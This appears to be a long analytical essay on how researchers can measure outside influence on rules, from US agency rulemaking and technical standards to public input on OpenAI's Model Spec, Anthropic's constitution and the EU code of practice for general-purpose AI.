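The rush could also reduce the effect of public comments. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if a draft passed its public enquiry, they could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the standard's next version. Under this measure, a comment could help persuade a national body to vote against a draft, but could not improve the version about to take effect. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. They may not have used it for EN 18286, since a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed in June. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the committee also planned strict time limits for resolving comments.

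More evidence may eventually become public. After a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission's proposal for a new standardisation law contains transparency and inclusivity requirements.

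### How process tracing tests an explanation

Process tracing checks whether the evidence fits one explanation better than another, so it can go beyond asking who was influential. Two of its standard tests come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, though passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a hypothesis, though failing weakens it only slightly.

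The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false

The researcher multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the hypothesis, for the invented rule on product faults, is that the consumer group's letter caused the agency to shorten the deadline from 60 days to 50. The researcher initially gives this hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and makes the following estimates.

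| Evidence | Chance if the letter was the cause | Chance if it was not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter arrived before staff chose 50 days | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| It arrived afterwards | 2% | 30% | 0.07 | 6% |
| An internal memo credits the letter | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| No such memo turns up | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 45% |

The letter's arrival date is a hoop test. A letter that arrived too late almost rules out the hypothesis, leaving only the chance that the group had made the same argument by phone. A letter that arrived in time adds little support, because most letters do. The memo is a smoking gun because finding it would nearly confirm the hypothesis. Officials rarely write such memos, so its absence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the letter arrived in time and the memo exists, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 28, which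 gives a probability of about 97%.

The estimates are judgements, and another researcher could choose different ones, but writing them down makes the disagreement specific. Someone who thinks officials often credit outsiders out of politeness might raise the 1% to 10%, which would lower the memo's ratio from 20 to 2. The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two officials who remember a meeting in the same way may have discussed it since, in which case their accounts are not independent.

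### Human rights wording in ISO 26000

Atler's account of ISO 26000 concerns the influence of John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, and his team. In 2008 Ruggie presented a framework under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and should use "due diligence" to find and address the harm they cause. The standard, published in 2010, contains guidance on human rights due diligence that resembles Ruggie's framework.

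The claim that the framework shaped this guidance passes the hoop test of timing, since ISO's experts kept drafting for two years after the framework appeared. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence, because experts in the working group came from the same human rights organisations and governments that had taken part in the UN debate and might have proposed similar language anyway.

A dispute over one idea in ISO's 2009 draft is a clearer test of whether an outside objection changed the text. The draft suggested that an organisation's responsibility to use its influence over others generally grows with its ability to do so. In a note that November, Ruggie argued that the ability to influence someone does not by itself create a responsibility. The final standard states that organisations do not always have a responsibility to use their influence just because they can.

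The timing fits and the change matches the specific objection, which would be something of a coincidence if the note had played no part. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies also had an obvious interest in removing the draft's wording and could have asked for the same change. A record of the drafters discussing the note would help to separate the two explanations.

### Privacy research and the Battery Status API

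The W3C's Battery Status API lets a website read how much charge a visitor's device has left, for example to save power. A 2012 version of the specification stated that this had "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting", so browsers could share the information without asking the user. Fingerprinting means recognising a device by its characteristics.

Olejnik and colleagues tested that claim in *The Leaking Battery* (2015). Firefox on Linux reported the charge so precisely that a website could work out the battery's capacity. Capacity and charge level together could identify a device for a short time, even if its owner had deleted tracking cookies. Devices with old batteries of unusual capacity were at greater risk. The researchers proposed rounding the readings, which would remove most of the risk without making the feature less useful.

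They also filed a bug report with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which accepted it and rounded the readings. This is close to conclusive evidence that the report caused the change to Firefox, since the request and the response are in the same record and Mozilla made the change they had asked for. Mozilla might have noticed the problem eventually, but there is little sign that it was about to.

Evidence about the specification is a little weaker. A 2016 version, which came after the researchers' finding and matches it, included a warning that browsers should not expose high-precision readings. But the W3C had also begun to review the privacy of its specifications more systematically, so a reviewer might have raised the point independently.

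The biggest change happened in browsers rather than in the W3C's text. Mozilla decided in 2016 to stop giving websites access to battery status, and the developers of WebKit, Apple's Safari engine, removed their code for it. Google's Chrome kept the feature. By then other researchers had found scripts on real websites that used battery readings to track people. *Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) described the removal as unprecedented. If browser makers almost never remove a feature for privacy reasons, the privacy research is a much better explanation than routine cleanup. The feature also had few legitimate users, which made it easier to remove, and the same research might have had less effect on a feature that many websites needed.

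All three had worked on the research whose effects they were describing, so their account calls for the same caution as any self-assessment. Outsiders can check most of it, though, because the specification's versions and Mozilla's bug reports are public.

### Human rights advocates at the IETF

Advocates have also tried to change how the IETF designs protocols in general, and the effect of this is harder to trace than a change to one feature. In October 2017 Niels ten Oever, who worked for the free expression group ARTICLE 19, and Corinne Cath, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, published RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*. It gives protocol designers a list of questions about topics such as privacy, censorship and accessibility. It is not a standard, because it came from a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, and no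 working group has to follow it.

The claim that RFC 8280 caused the IETF's increased use of encryption fails a hoop test because the IETF had decided to counter mass surveillance before work on the document began. In May 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the IETF declared in RFC 7258 that pervasive monitoring was an attack and that designers should work against it where possible. Ten Oever and others proposed the human rights research later that year. Individual advocates may still have contributed to the earlier decision.

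A narrower hypothesis would be easier to test, for example that a human rights review led a particular draft's authors to add a privacy warning. The review would have to come before the version with the warning, and the IETF's archives contain both dates. An email in which an author agrees to add the warning because of the review would be very strong evidence. A line thanking the reviewer would be much weaker evidence, since authors often thank people whose suggestions they did not use.

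Cath's doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), drew on interviews and observation among IETF participants. She found that many engineers saw their work as technical, not political, which made it hard for advocates to get human rights arguments taken seriously. Advocates therefore had to present their concerns as engineering problems. An email archive would contain the resulting technical arguments but often not the concerns behind them, so a researcher who searched it for "human rights" would underestimate the advocates' efforts.

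Cath was both a researcher and a co-author of RFC 8280, which gave her access an outsider would have lacked and a reason to present the effort as a success. She mostly described obstacles instead, so her account of them is more convincing than a similar one from someone who had opposed the project from the start.

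## Influence that the public record does not show

A comparison of a proposed rule with the final one covers only the period between them, and it can lead researchers to credit the comments for whatever changed. Groups can also talk to officials before a proposal exists, lobby the White House after comments close, or fund someone else's comment. Officials may soften a rule because they expect opposition. Researchers have used contact logs, unpublished drafts and grant records to study the lobbying and the funding. Officials' expectations are harder to study because they may leave no written record.

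### Contact before the proposal

The EPA does not have to record whom its staff talk to before it publishes a proposal, but it logged many of these contacts for its rules on toxic air pollutants. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, had law students sort the logs for 90 rules. It is the study Shapiro cited on changes favouring business.

The logs contained an average of 178 contacts per rule before the proposal. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts, such as calls, letters and meetings, and about 86 written exchanges arising from the EPA's requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so at least three rules in ten had no contact from them. Industry's informal contacts outnumbered those of public interest groups by about 120 to 1, compared with about 15 to 1 for comments on the published proposals.

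These counts measure access, and part of the imbalance is innocent, because the law required the EPA to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants in each industry, and companies had the data on those plants. But some companies supplied much more than data. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with a preamble, before the EPA had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". If so, some of the company's ideas were already in the proposal.

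Wagner and colleagues could not measure this influence, because companies got involved before the EPA had written a first draft. They did find that 83% of the significant changes the EPA made after the comment period weakened the rule. That figure is less reliable than the contact counts, because it depends on the EPA's own account of the changes and on the assumption that anything that weakened a rule came from industry. Coder agreement was also poor in some categories, with a score as low as 0.36.

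Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* starts earlier, with the advance notice that agencies sometimes publish before writing a proposal to describe what they might regulate and invite comments. The study covers 19 transport rules that began this way. Coders compared each advance notice with the proposal, or with the notice withdrawing the rule, and recorded whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation. Yackee's team then phoned people who had commented on the advance notices and asked whether they had also communicated privately with officials, which is known legally as "ex parte" contact.

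Of the 126 people who answered that question, 49 said yes. In Yackee's model, private contact was associated with a rise from 58% to 82% in the chance that the agency moved in the direction the person wanted. These people were more mixed than the EPA's contacts, with 39% from government (mostly state transport departments), 31% from business and 31% from elsewhere.

The 24-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who wanted less regulation on a given rule got the same result, so the 126 answers rest on 19 outcomes. Yackee allowed for this in her margins of error, but 19 is still a small number. Officials may also have preferred to talk to people who already agreed with them, and some respondents had to remember conversations from several years earlier.

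Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules. On the withdrawn rules, private contact was associated with a 41-point higher chance of getting the preferred result, compared with 18 points on the finished rules. Yackee called this comparison suggestive because it includes only 41 people on the withdrawn rules. She thought it gave some support to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecision-making. Studies of finished rules, such as Shapiro's, leave out withdrawn rules.

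### Review by the White House after comments close

After an agency revises a significant rule in response to comments, it usually has to send the new draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Outside groups can ask OMB for a meeting, and since 1993 OMB has had to log these meetings. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, matched the logs with 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on 126 of them (8%).

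Haeder and Yackee then used free plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft that each agency had sent to OMB with the published rule. In the lobbied rules, an average of 18% of the text had changed, with a median of 11%. The drafts already included the agencies' responses to public comments, so the comments probably did not cause these changes. A researcher who had only the proposed and final rules might still have attributed them to the comments. OMB review may also explain some of the revised obligations that Fan and Yao could not match to any comment.

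In one case, the US Food and Drug Administration was ending an exemption that let certain drugs use ozone-depleting substances. A group submitted a document to OMB asking to delay the change for one asthma drug, and the published rule gave that drug an extra year. The timing and specificity of the request make this a fairly strong example, although Haeder and Yackee treat it only as suggestive.

The other example is harder to interpret. The union for Social Security judges met OMB about a draft that took hearing scheduling away from judges and set a minimum number of cases per year. The published rule turned the scheduling programme into a three-year pilot and dropped the minimum. But the union left no document at the meeting, and many of its members had already raised similar concerns in public comments. The meeting may have persuaded OMB, or OMB may have already shared the concerns.

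Across the lobbied rules, each additional meeting with only industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of changed text. The estimate for meetings with only public interest groups was larger, at 5.0 points per meeting, but it was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −1.4 to 11.4), and Haeder and Yackee concluded that those groups did not have the same influence. Public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, according to a later summary of the findings, The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). (OIRA is the part of OMB that reviews rules.) These cases are too few to show that OMB ignores public interest groups.

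The percentage of changed text also does not show whether a rule became stricter or looser after an industry meeting. OMB may have wanted changes for its own reasons. Haeder and Yackee mention a government audit that found OMB's recommendations on seven of 11 rules partly resembled those of outside groups, but the audit did not conclude that the groups had caused them. Haeder and Yackee describe their own result as an association that may not be causal.

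A published rule may still change. The EPA later revised 63 of the 90 rules in Wagner and colleagues' study, on average five times each, and most of these revisions involved no public comment. Wagner and colleagues also describe a wood-preserving rule that drew comments from 267 people and groups, only three of which took part in the court case that followed. The case undercut positions that environmental groups had won during the comment period. A coder who stopped at the final rule would have recorded those positions as successes for the groups.

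### Comments from groups that a company funds

The public record normally names the organisation that sent a comment but not its donors. But American corporate foundations must list their grants of more than $5,000 on tax forms, and *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched grants from large companies' foundations with comments that companies and non-profits sent between 2003 and 2016.

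In a given year, the chance that a particular company and a particular non-profit commented on the same rule was about 0.18%. If the company had given the non-profit a grant that year or the year before, the chance was 76% higher, or about 0.31%. Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect drug companies giving money to health charities that comment on the same sorts of rules. In their strictest model, grants made the year after a comment had no such link.

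Bertrand and colleagues also compared the pairs' comments using a form of cosine similarity. After a grant, a pair's comments were more similar than usual by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This shift is small, enough to move a pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd if similarity scores follow a bell curve. The estimate is only borderline significant. They also checked that the similar comments were not taking opposite sides in similar words.

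In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works to improve access to housing and credit for poorer families. The next year, both commented on a rule requiring lenders to keep part of the risk on mortgages unless the loans were safe enough to be exempt. Both argued that requiring large down payments for the exemption would keep people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues do not allege deception, and the institute had its own obvious reasons to take that position.

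In the same study, when a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment than to those of other companies. This suggests that the agency gave the company more attention, but the discussion only explains the rule, and its wording can change without any change in what the rule requires.

Grants might persuade non-profits to change their position, or they might help those that already agree to speak up. Either way, an agency that does not know about the money may think it has heard from two independent groups. Researchers can make the same mistake. If the Greenlining Institute got what it asked for, a coder would probably record a success for a public interest group. The advantage Dwidar found for coalitions of different kinds of organisation could also partly reflect companies funding some of the members.

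It is hard to say how common this is. Companies in the study gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent on lobbying the same agencies. Much of that money probably had nothing to do with rules. A related paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. But the grant records leave out direct gifts from companies and personal gifts from executives, which would hide a link better.

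Grant records also cannot show what a donor intended, but leaked documents sometimes can. Bertrand and colleagues cite an email from an executive at Monsanto, which was funding advocates to oppose a ban on its weedkiller Roundup. The executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

### Rules that officials soften in advance

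Officials who have dealt with an industry for years can often predict its objections without a meeting. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes research on how business lobbying can intimidate agencies and notes that political scientists have traditionally looked for influence in the differences between proposed and final rules. If the agency has already made concessions in the proposal, the two versions may not differ.

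Brian Libgober has modelled rulemaking as a game in which the agency chooses its proposal strategically and groups then decide whether to comment. The invented rule on product faults gives a simplified example of this kind of reasoning. Suppose the agency's staff want companies to report faults within 40 days, while a trade association wants 70 days and would sue over anything below 60. The staff think a lawsuit would be as bad as a deadline 25 days longer than they want. A 60-day deadline is only 20 days longer, so they propose 60. The association does not sue, and 60 days becomes the final rule.

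Suppose the same rule also sets a deadline for companies to warn customers about a fault. The agency proposes 30 days, and a small charity asks for 20. The agency's staff had already decided on 20 after finishing their own study.

| Group | Wanted | Proposed | Final | Final without the group | Success from the draft | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | 70 days | 60 days | 60 days | 40 days | 0 | 20 |
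| Charity | 20 days | 30 days | 20 days | 20 days | 10 | 0 |

The association moved its deadline by 20 days and the charity changed nothing, but someone who compared the proposed and final rules would conclude that only the charity had influence. Such comparisons understate the influence of insiders when agencies anticipate what they want, and overstate the influence of outsiders who ask for what the agency would have done anyway. A larger sample would not remove either error if agencies regularly anticipate the same groups.

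The association's influence score is 20 if its known willingness to sue counts as input, and zero if only comments and meetings count. A researcher therefore needs to choose a definition of input before collecting data.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that the EPA may instead have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, which could explain its many weakening changes. A researcher would need internal documents to distinguish this from anticipation. A draft with a 40-day deadline, followed by a memo about the risk of a lawsuit, would be good evidence of anticipation, but no archive would contain the 40-day figure if the staff never wrote it down.

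Agencies may also anticipate politicians. *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter 2013) proposes a model in which an agency bases its proposal on what Congress and the president want, then adjusts it in response to interest groups. If that is right, the comment period captures much more of the groups' influence than it would if agencies anticipated the groups. Researchers could test the two accounts by comparing proposals made under the same president and Congress. If agencies anticipate groups, their proposals should be softer where a well-funded group is ready to sue.

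### False names and machine-written comments

Comments can also misrepresent who is taking part. In 2017 the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student had sent 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. The investigators could trace the comments with subpoenas, which academic researchers cannot issue.

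The FCC repealed the rules that December. If a researcher counted each comment as one person, these two batches alone would give "individuals" a success rate of 52% (8.5 million out of 16.2 million), although the people named had not taken part. Judge-Lord's method is less vulnerable to this error because it groups copied letters into coalitions, but a researcher using it could still mistake a company-funded campaign for one with millions of genuine supporters.

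Software can find copied letters because they share phrases, but a language model can word every letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and later had them withdrawn. People who tried to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Language models have become much better since then. A search for shared ten-word phrases, like Judge-Lord's, could treat such letters as the work of 1,001 separate people.

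Machine-written comments could also reduce the influence of genuine ones. Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018), in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, use the term "haystack problem" for the risk that an agency will miss a valuable comment among a huge number of others. The final rule would not show this, because an overlooked commenter would get the same score as one whose argument the agency had read and rejected.

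## Public input on AI behaviour rules so far

AI behaviour rules are published documents that set out how an AI model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The company writes the document, revises it when it chooses and tries to train its models to follow it. A change in the wording affects users only if it changes how a model behaves, so a researcher studying public influence on a model would have to show both that outside input changed the document and that the new wording changed the model's behaviour. Studies of American rulemaking mostly look only at changes to the text, because a final rule is legally binding.

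### How OpenAI turned rankings into proposals

OpenAI had consulted people on its rules before. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that early insights from pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications". This is attributed influence, claimed by the company that asked for the input.

The study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is better documented. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant saw five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. The researchers chose requests whose best answer was a matter of opinion.

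To compare the participants' rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. They then looked for disagreements between the participants and the model, and used two methods to draft changes to the Spec that would resolve them. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether each one raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as a conversation in which participants would have wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading everything by hand would not work with many more participants.

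In notice and comment, a group writes its own request, but in OpenAI's exercise a researcher or a model wrote it on the participants' behalf. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. If the researcher or model misread the rankings, OpenAI could adopt the resulting proposal in full without giving the participants what they wanted.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It also warned that proposals to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed.

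### Why 80% agreement is hard to interpret

On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI does not explain how it counted agreement. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would agree with participants half the time, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.6.

Some of the agreement may also be unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. The study does not report how often the same model would have agreed with participants without being given the Spec. If that figure were 75%, the Spec would account for very little of the agreement.

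High agreement also leaves little room to detect influence. Suppose participants judge 100 pairs of answers and the Spec matches their preference on 80. A company that ignores them still scores 80, while one that adopts their preference on a tenth of the disputed pairs scores 82. No company could score 100, because the participants also disagreed with each other. The gap between a token consultation and a fairly responsive one might therefore be a couple of points, and OpenAI warns that results can change with the model that does the ranking.

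Participants who agreed with the Spec might have kept some rules from being weakened, but the study gives no evidence that anyone at OpenAI was considering weakening them.

The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants could have changed the text in these areas, so what OpenAI did there is more informative than the average.

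### What happened to three of the proposals

Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same adopted change and the same two rejected proposals.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision, August 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any topic | Adopted | In the Model Spec by October 2025 |
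| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Still barred in October 2025 |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Announced in October 2025, shelved in March 2026 |

Comparing the two texts makes the adopted change look less like a success for the participants. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a specific politician, party or campaign, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The October version (2025) allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic or subject, on the same condition. Both versions include an example in which the model correctly writes a persuasive speech for an election candidate. OwnYourAI's summary of the old rule leaves out the words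 about specific politicians, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

The new wording is clearer, and a model might apply it more consistently. But it is a clarification, and American agencies in Shapiro's study granted requests for clarification most readily. OpenAI drew a similar distinction between clarifications and changes of principle.

A software comparison would also pick up other edits in the same section of the October version. In April, the correct reply to a request for a letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities was a bare refusal. By October, the model was supposed to refuse and then offer to draft a letter that did not target anyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this change as part of a general move to a refusal style called "safe completion", which came out of separate work, though a researcher might credit it to the participants. The notes for September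 2025 credit the participants with "several other improvements" but do not say what these were. None of the three later updates in the notes, up to August 2026, mentions the study.

OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content because of the risk of individual targeting on a mass scale. This is a serious reason, but participants had no opportunity to respond to it. They ranked replies to single requests and were not asked what would happen if millions of people received such replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its design did not capture wider social effects of this kind. Participants could show that they liked a tailored answer, but they could not address the objection that decided the matter, so on this question the exercise comes close to token consultation, even if nobody intended it.

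### The rule on erotica

Whether public input on erotica counts as having changed the outcome depends on the date of measurement. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI wanted more research and product work first. Less than two months later, its chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely. A coder would have recorded a failure in September 2025, a success in October and another failure the following spring.

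The study probably did not cause the October announcement either. OpenAI had already said in April that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to provide one. If outsiders moved the company towards erotica, the people who wrote in during 2024 are more likely to have done so than those who ranked answers in 2025.

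The people who stopped OpenAI's plan for an erotic ChatGPT were mostly not members of the public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report, OpenAI delayed the plan twice before staff, advisers and investors pushed the company to drop it. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) gives the company's explanation that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Both accounts may be true. But comparing the survey data with the Model Spec would show only that the public had asked for something and not got it, not who had objected.

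### From the Model Spec to the model

Even a change to OpenAI's Model Spec that clearly came from the public might not reach users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why OpenAI's models do not fully follow the document. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something else, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

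Work on a behaviour can also come before the Spec describes it. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and much of the text summarises work its staff have already done. For example, OpenAI developed the "safe completion" style before adding it to the Spec in September 2025. A researcher who found a new sentence in the Spec and a matching change in the model might conclude that the sentence caused the change, when both came from the same earlier decision.

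The closest thing to a test of the models against the participants' views came in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) started with about 15,000 criteria that the participants had rated or written themselves for 986 requests. They then used language models and human reviewers to reduce these to at most four compatible criteria per request. One request asked for help adopting a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. The four criteria were that the model should give no instructions, explain the legal risks, avoid making bribery seem normal and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. GPT-5's chat version met two, and its reasoning version met all four.

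All five models tested scored well above 50%, and the reasoning versions did better than the chat versions. An internal version of GPT-5 that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. The scores are a rough guide to what people want. When 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests, they preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 75% when the researchers first combined everyone's rankings. The short list of criteria favours the majority, because it keeps the most highly rated criteria and drops those that conflict with them.

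The evidence on OpenAI links the rankings to one clarified sentence, but it does not show whether the 2025 study changed any model. The tests included GPT-5, released before the September revision, and GPT-5.2, released after it, but those models differ in many other ways. The scores are also averages over all kinds of requests, few of which involve the reworded rule on political content.

That sentence will be harder to trace because in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human autonomy, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that many passages had moved or changed wording, often piecemeal, while the document's philosophy and practical effect stayed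 much the same. Software that pairs old sentences with new ones could easily mistake this for a large change in policy, as it did when the EPA renumbered its sections. OpenAI also said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, tested the link that is missing at OpenAI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", at that time a list of principles a model used to judge its own answers. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a different constitution.

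Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, although most statements had broad support. The researchers kept statements that people in both groups supported, merged duplicates and rewrote them in the form the training method needed. They left out divisive statements, such as those about whether the common good should come before individual liberty, which left the most contested questions to the company.

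Anthropic estimated that its own constitution and the one drafted from public input shared about half their concepts and values. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour rather than list bad behaviour. The 50% is not comparable with OpenAI's 80%, because Anthropic compared lists of principles and OpenAI compared rankings of answers. But a company whose rules start further from the public's views has more room to show that public input changed them.

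Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. Of these cases, this one comes closest to observing a counterfactual, because the researchers could see what a similar model did without the public's text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. People who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless, and their answers to political survey questions reflected similar views. The main difference was on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, disability and physical appearance.

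So a text that differed in about half its ideas produced a model that behaved much the same on most tests. The models may have differed in areas the tests did not cover, such as how balanced their answers were on a controversial topic. Still, the result is a reason not to use the amount of changed text to measure how much the public changed the model.

Anthropic did not release the model trained on the public constitution, but it did use one principle from the public input in a released model. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, the company reported that it had added a principle that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that this had reduced stereotype bias. This case links a public vote to a change in the text, and that change to a measured difference in a released model. However, it involves only one principle, and the only account of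 its effect comes from Anthropic. The company might have added something similar without the vote, but that is less likely because its earlier constitution had paid less attention to disability.

### Outside input to the 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts while writing the document, and would continue to consult experts in fields including law, philosophy, theology and psychology. It also asked earlier Claude models for comments.

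Unlike people ranking four answers in a public vote, experts can read a whole draft and find flaws in its reasoning. They can also answer the company's objections. But Anthropic chose the experts, and it has not published their comments next to successive drafts. Readers can see the final wording but not what any expert asked for, so they cannot tell whether the experts changed it.

It is also unclear whether the principle on disability influenced the new constitution, which includes the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh. This is compatible with what the participants wanted in 2023, but it is so general that Anthropic could have written it without them.

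### The drafts of the European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a much better record of drafts. It covers transparency, copyright and safety for companies that develop models such as GPT or Claude. It is a behaviour rule only in a loose sense, because it does not dictate what a chatbot should reply, but it is the main case in which outsiders commented on successive public drafts of rules for these models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe it in *Regulating AI Agents* as voluntary guidance on how to comply with the AI Act.

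The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and about 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Anyone can compare these versions, unlike drafts of the standards that JTC 21 is writing in private.

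The first two drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination in the main list of "systemic risks" that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Between the second draft in December and the third in March, the drafters moved it to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider, although civil society groups had wanted it to stay on the main list. The final code requires every such developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

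Critics blamed lobbying by technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also investigated JTC 21, complained that model developers were invited to special workshops with the chairs while other participants had far less opportunity to speak. This is evidence of access, but the change also has a possible legal explanation. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The chairs might have moved discrimination for that reason, without any pressure from industry. The written comments on each draft would help to separate the two explanations, but the Commission published the drafts without most of them.

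The companies did not call the result a victory. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Groups representing authors and other rights holders complained that the copyright chapter failed to protect them. Both sides had reason to play down their success, as in the trade policy disputes that Dür described.

The strictness of the code also does not show whether outside stakeholders changed it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But they also find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little. A study that compared the code with the Act would probably conclude that safety advocates had succeeded on misuse. If the study compared the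 code with its first draft instead, the result would depend on how many of the misuse measures the chairs had written before anyone commented.

It is even harder to tell whether the code changes what companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it, but each had published its own framework for managing severe risks before the first draft appeared. If one of them tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, it may be following the code or doing what it would have done anyway.

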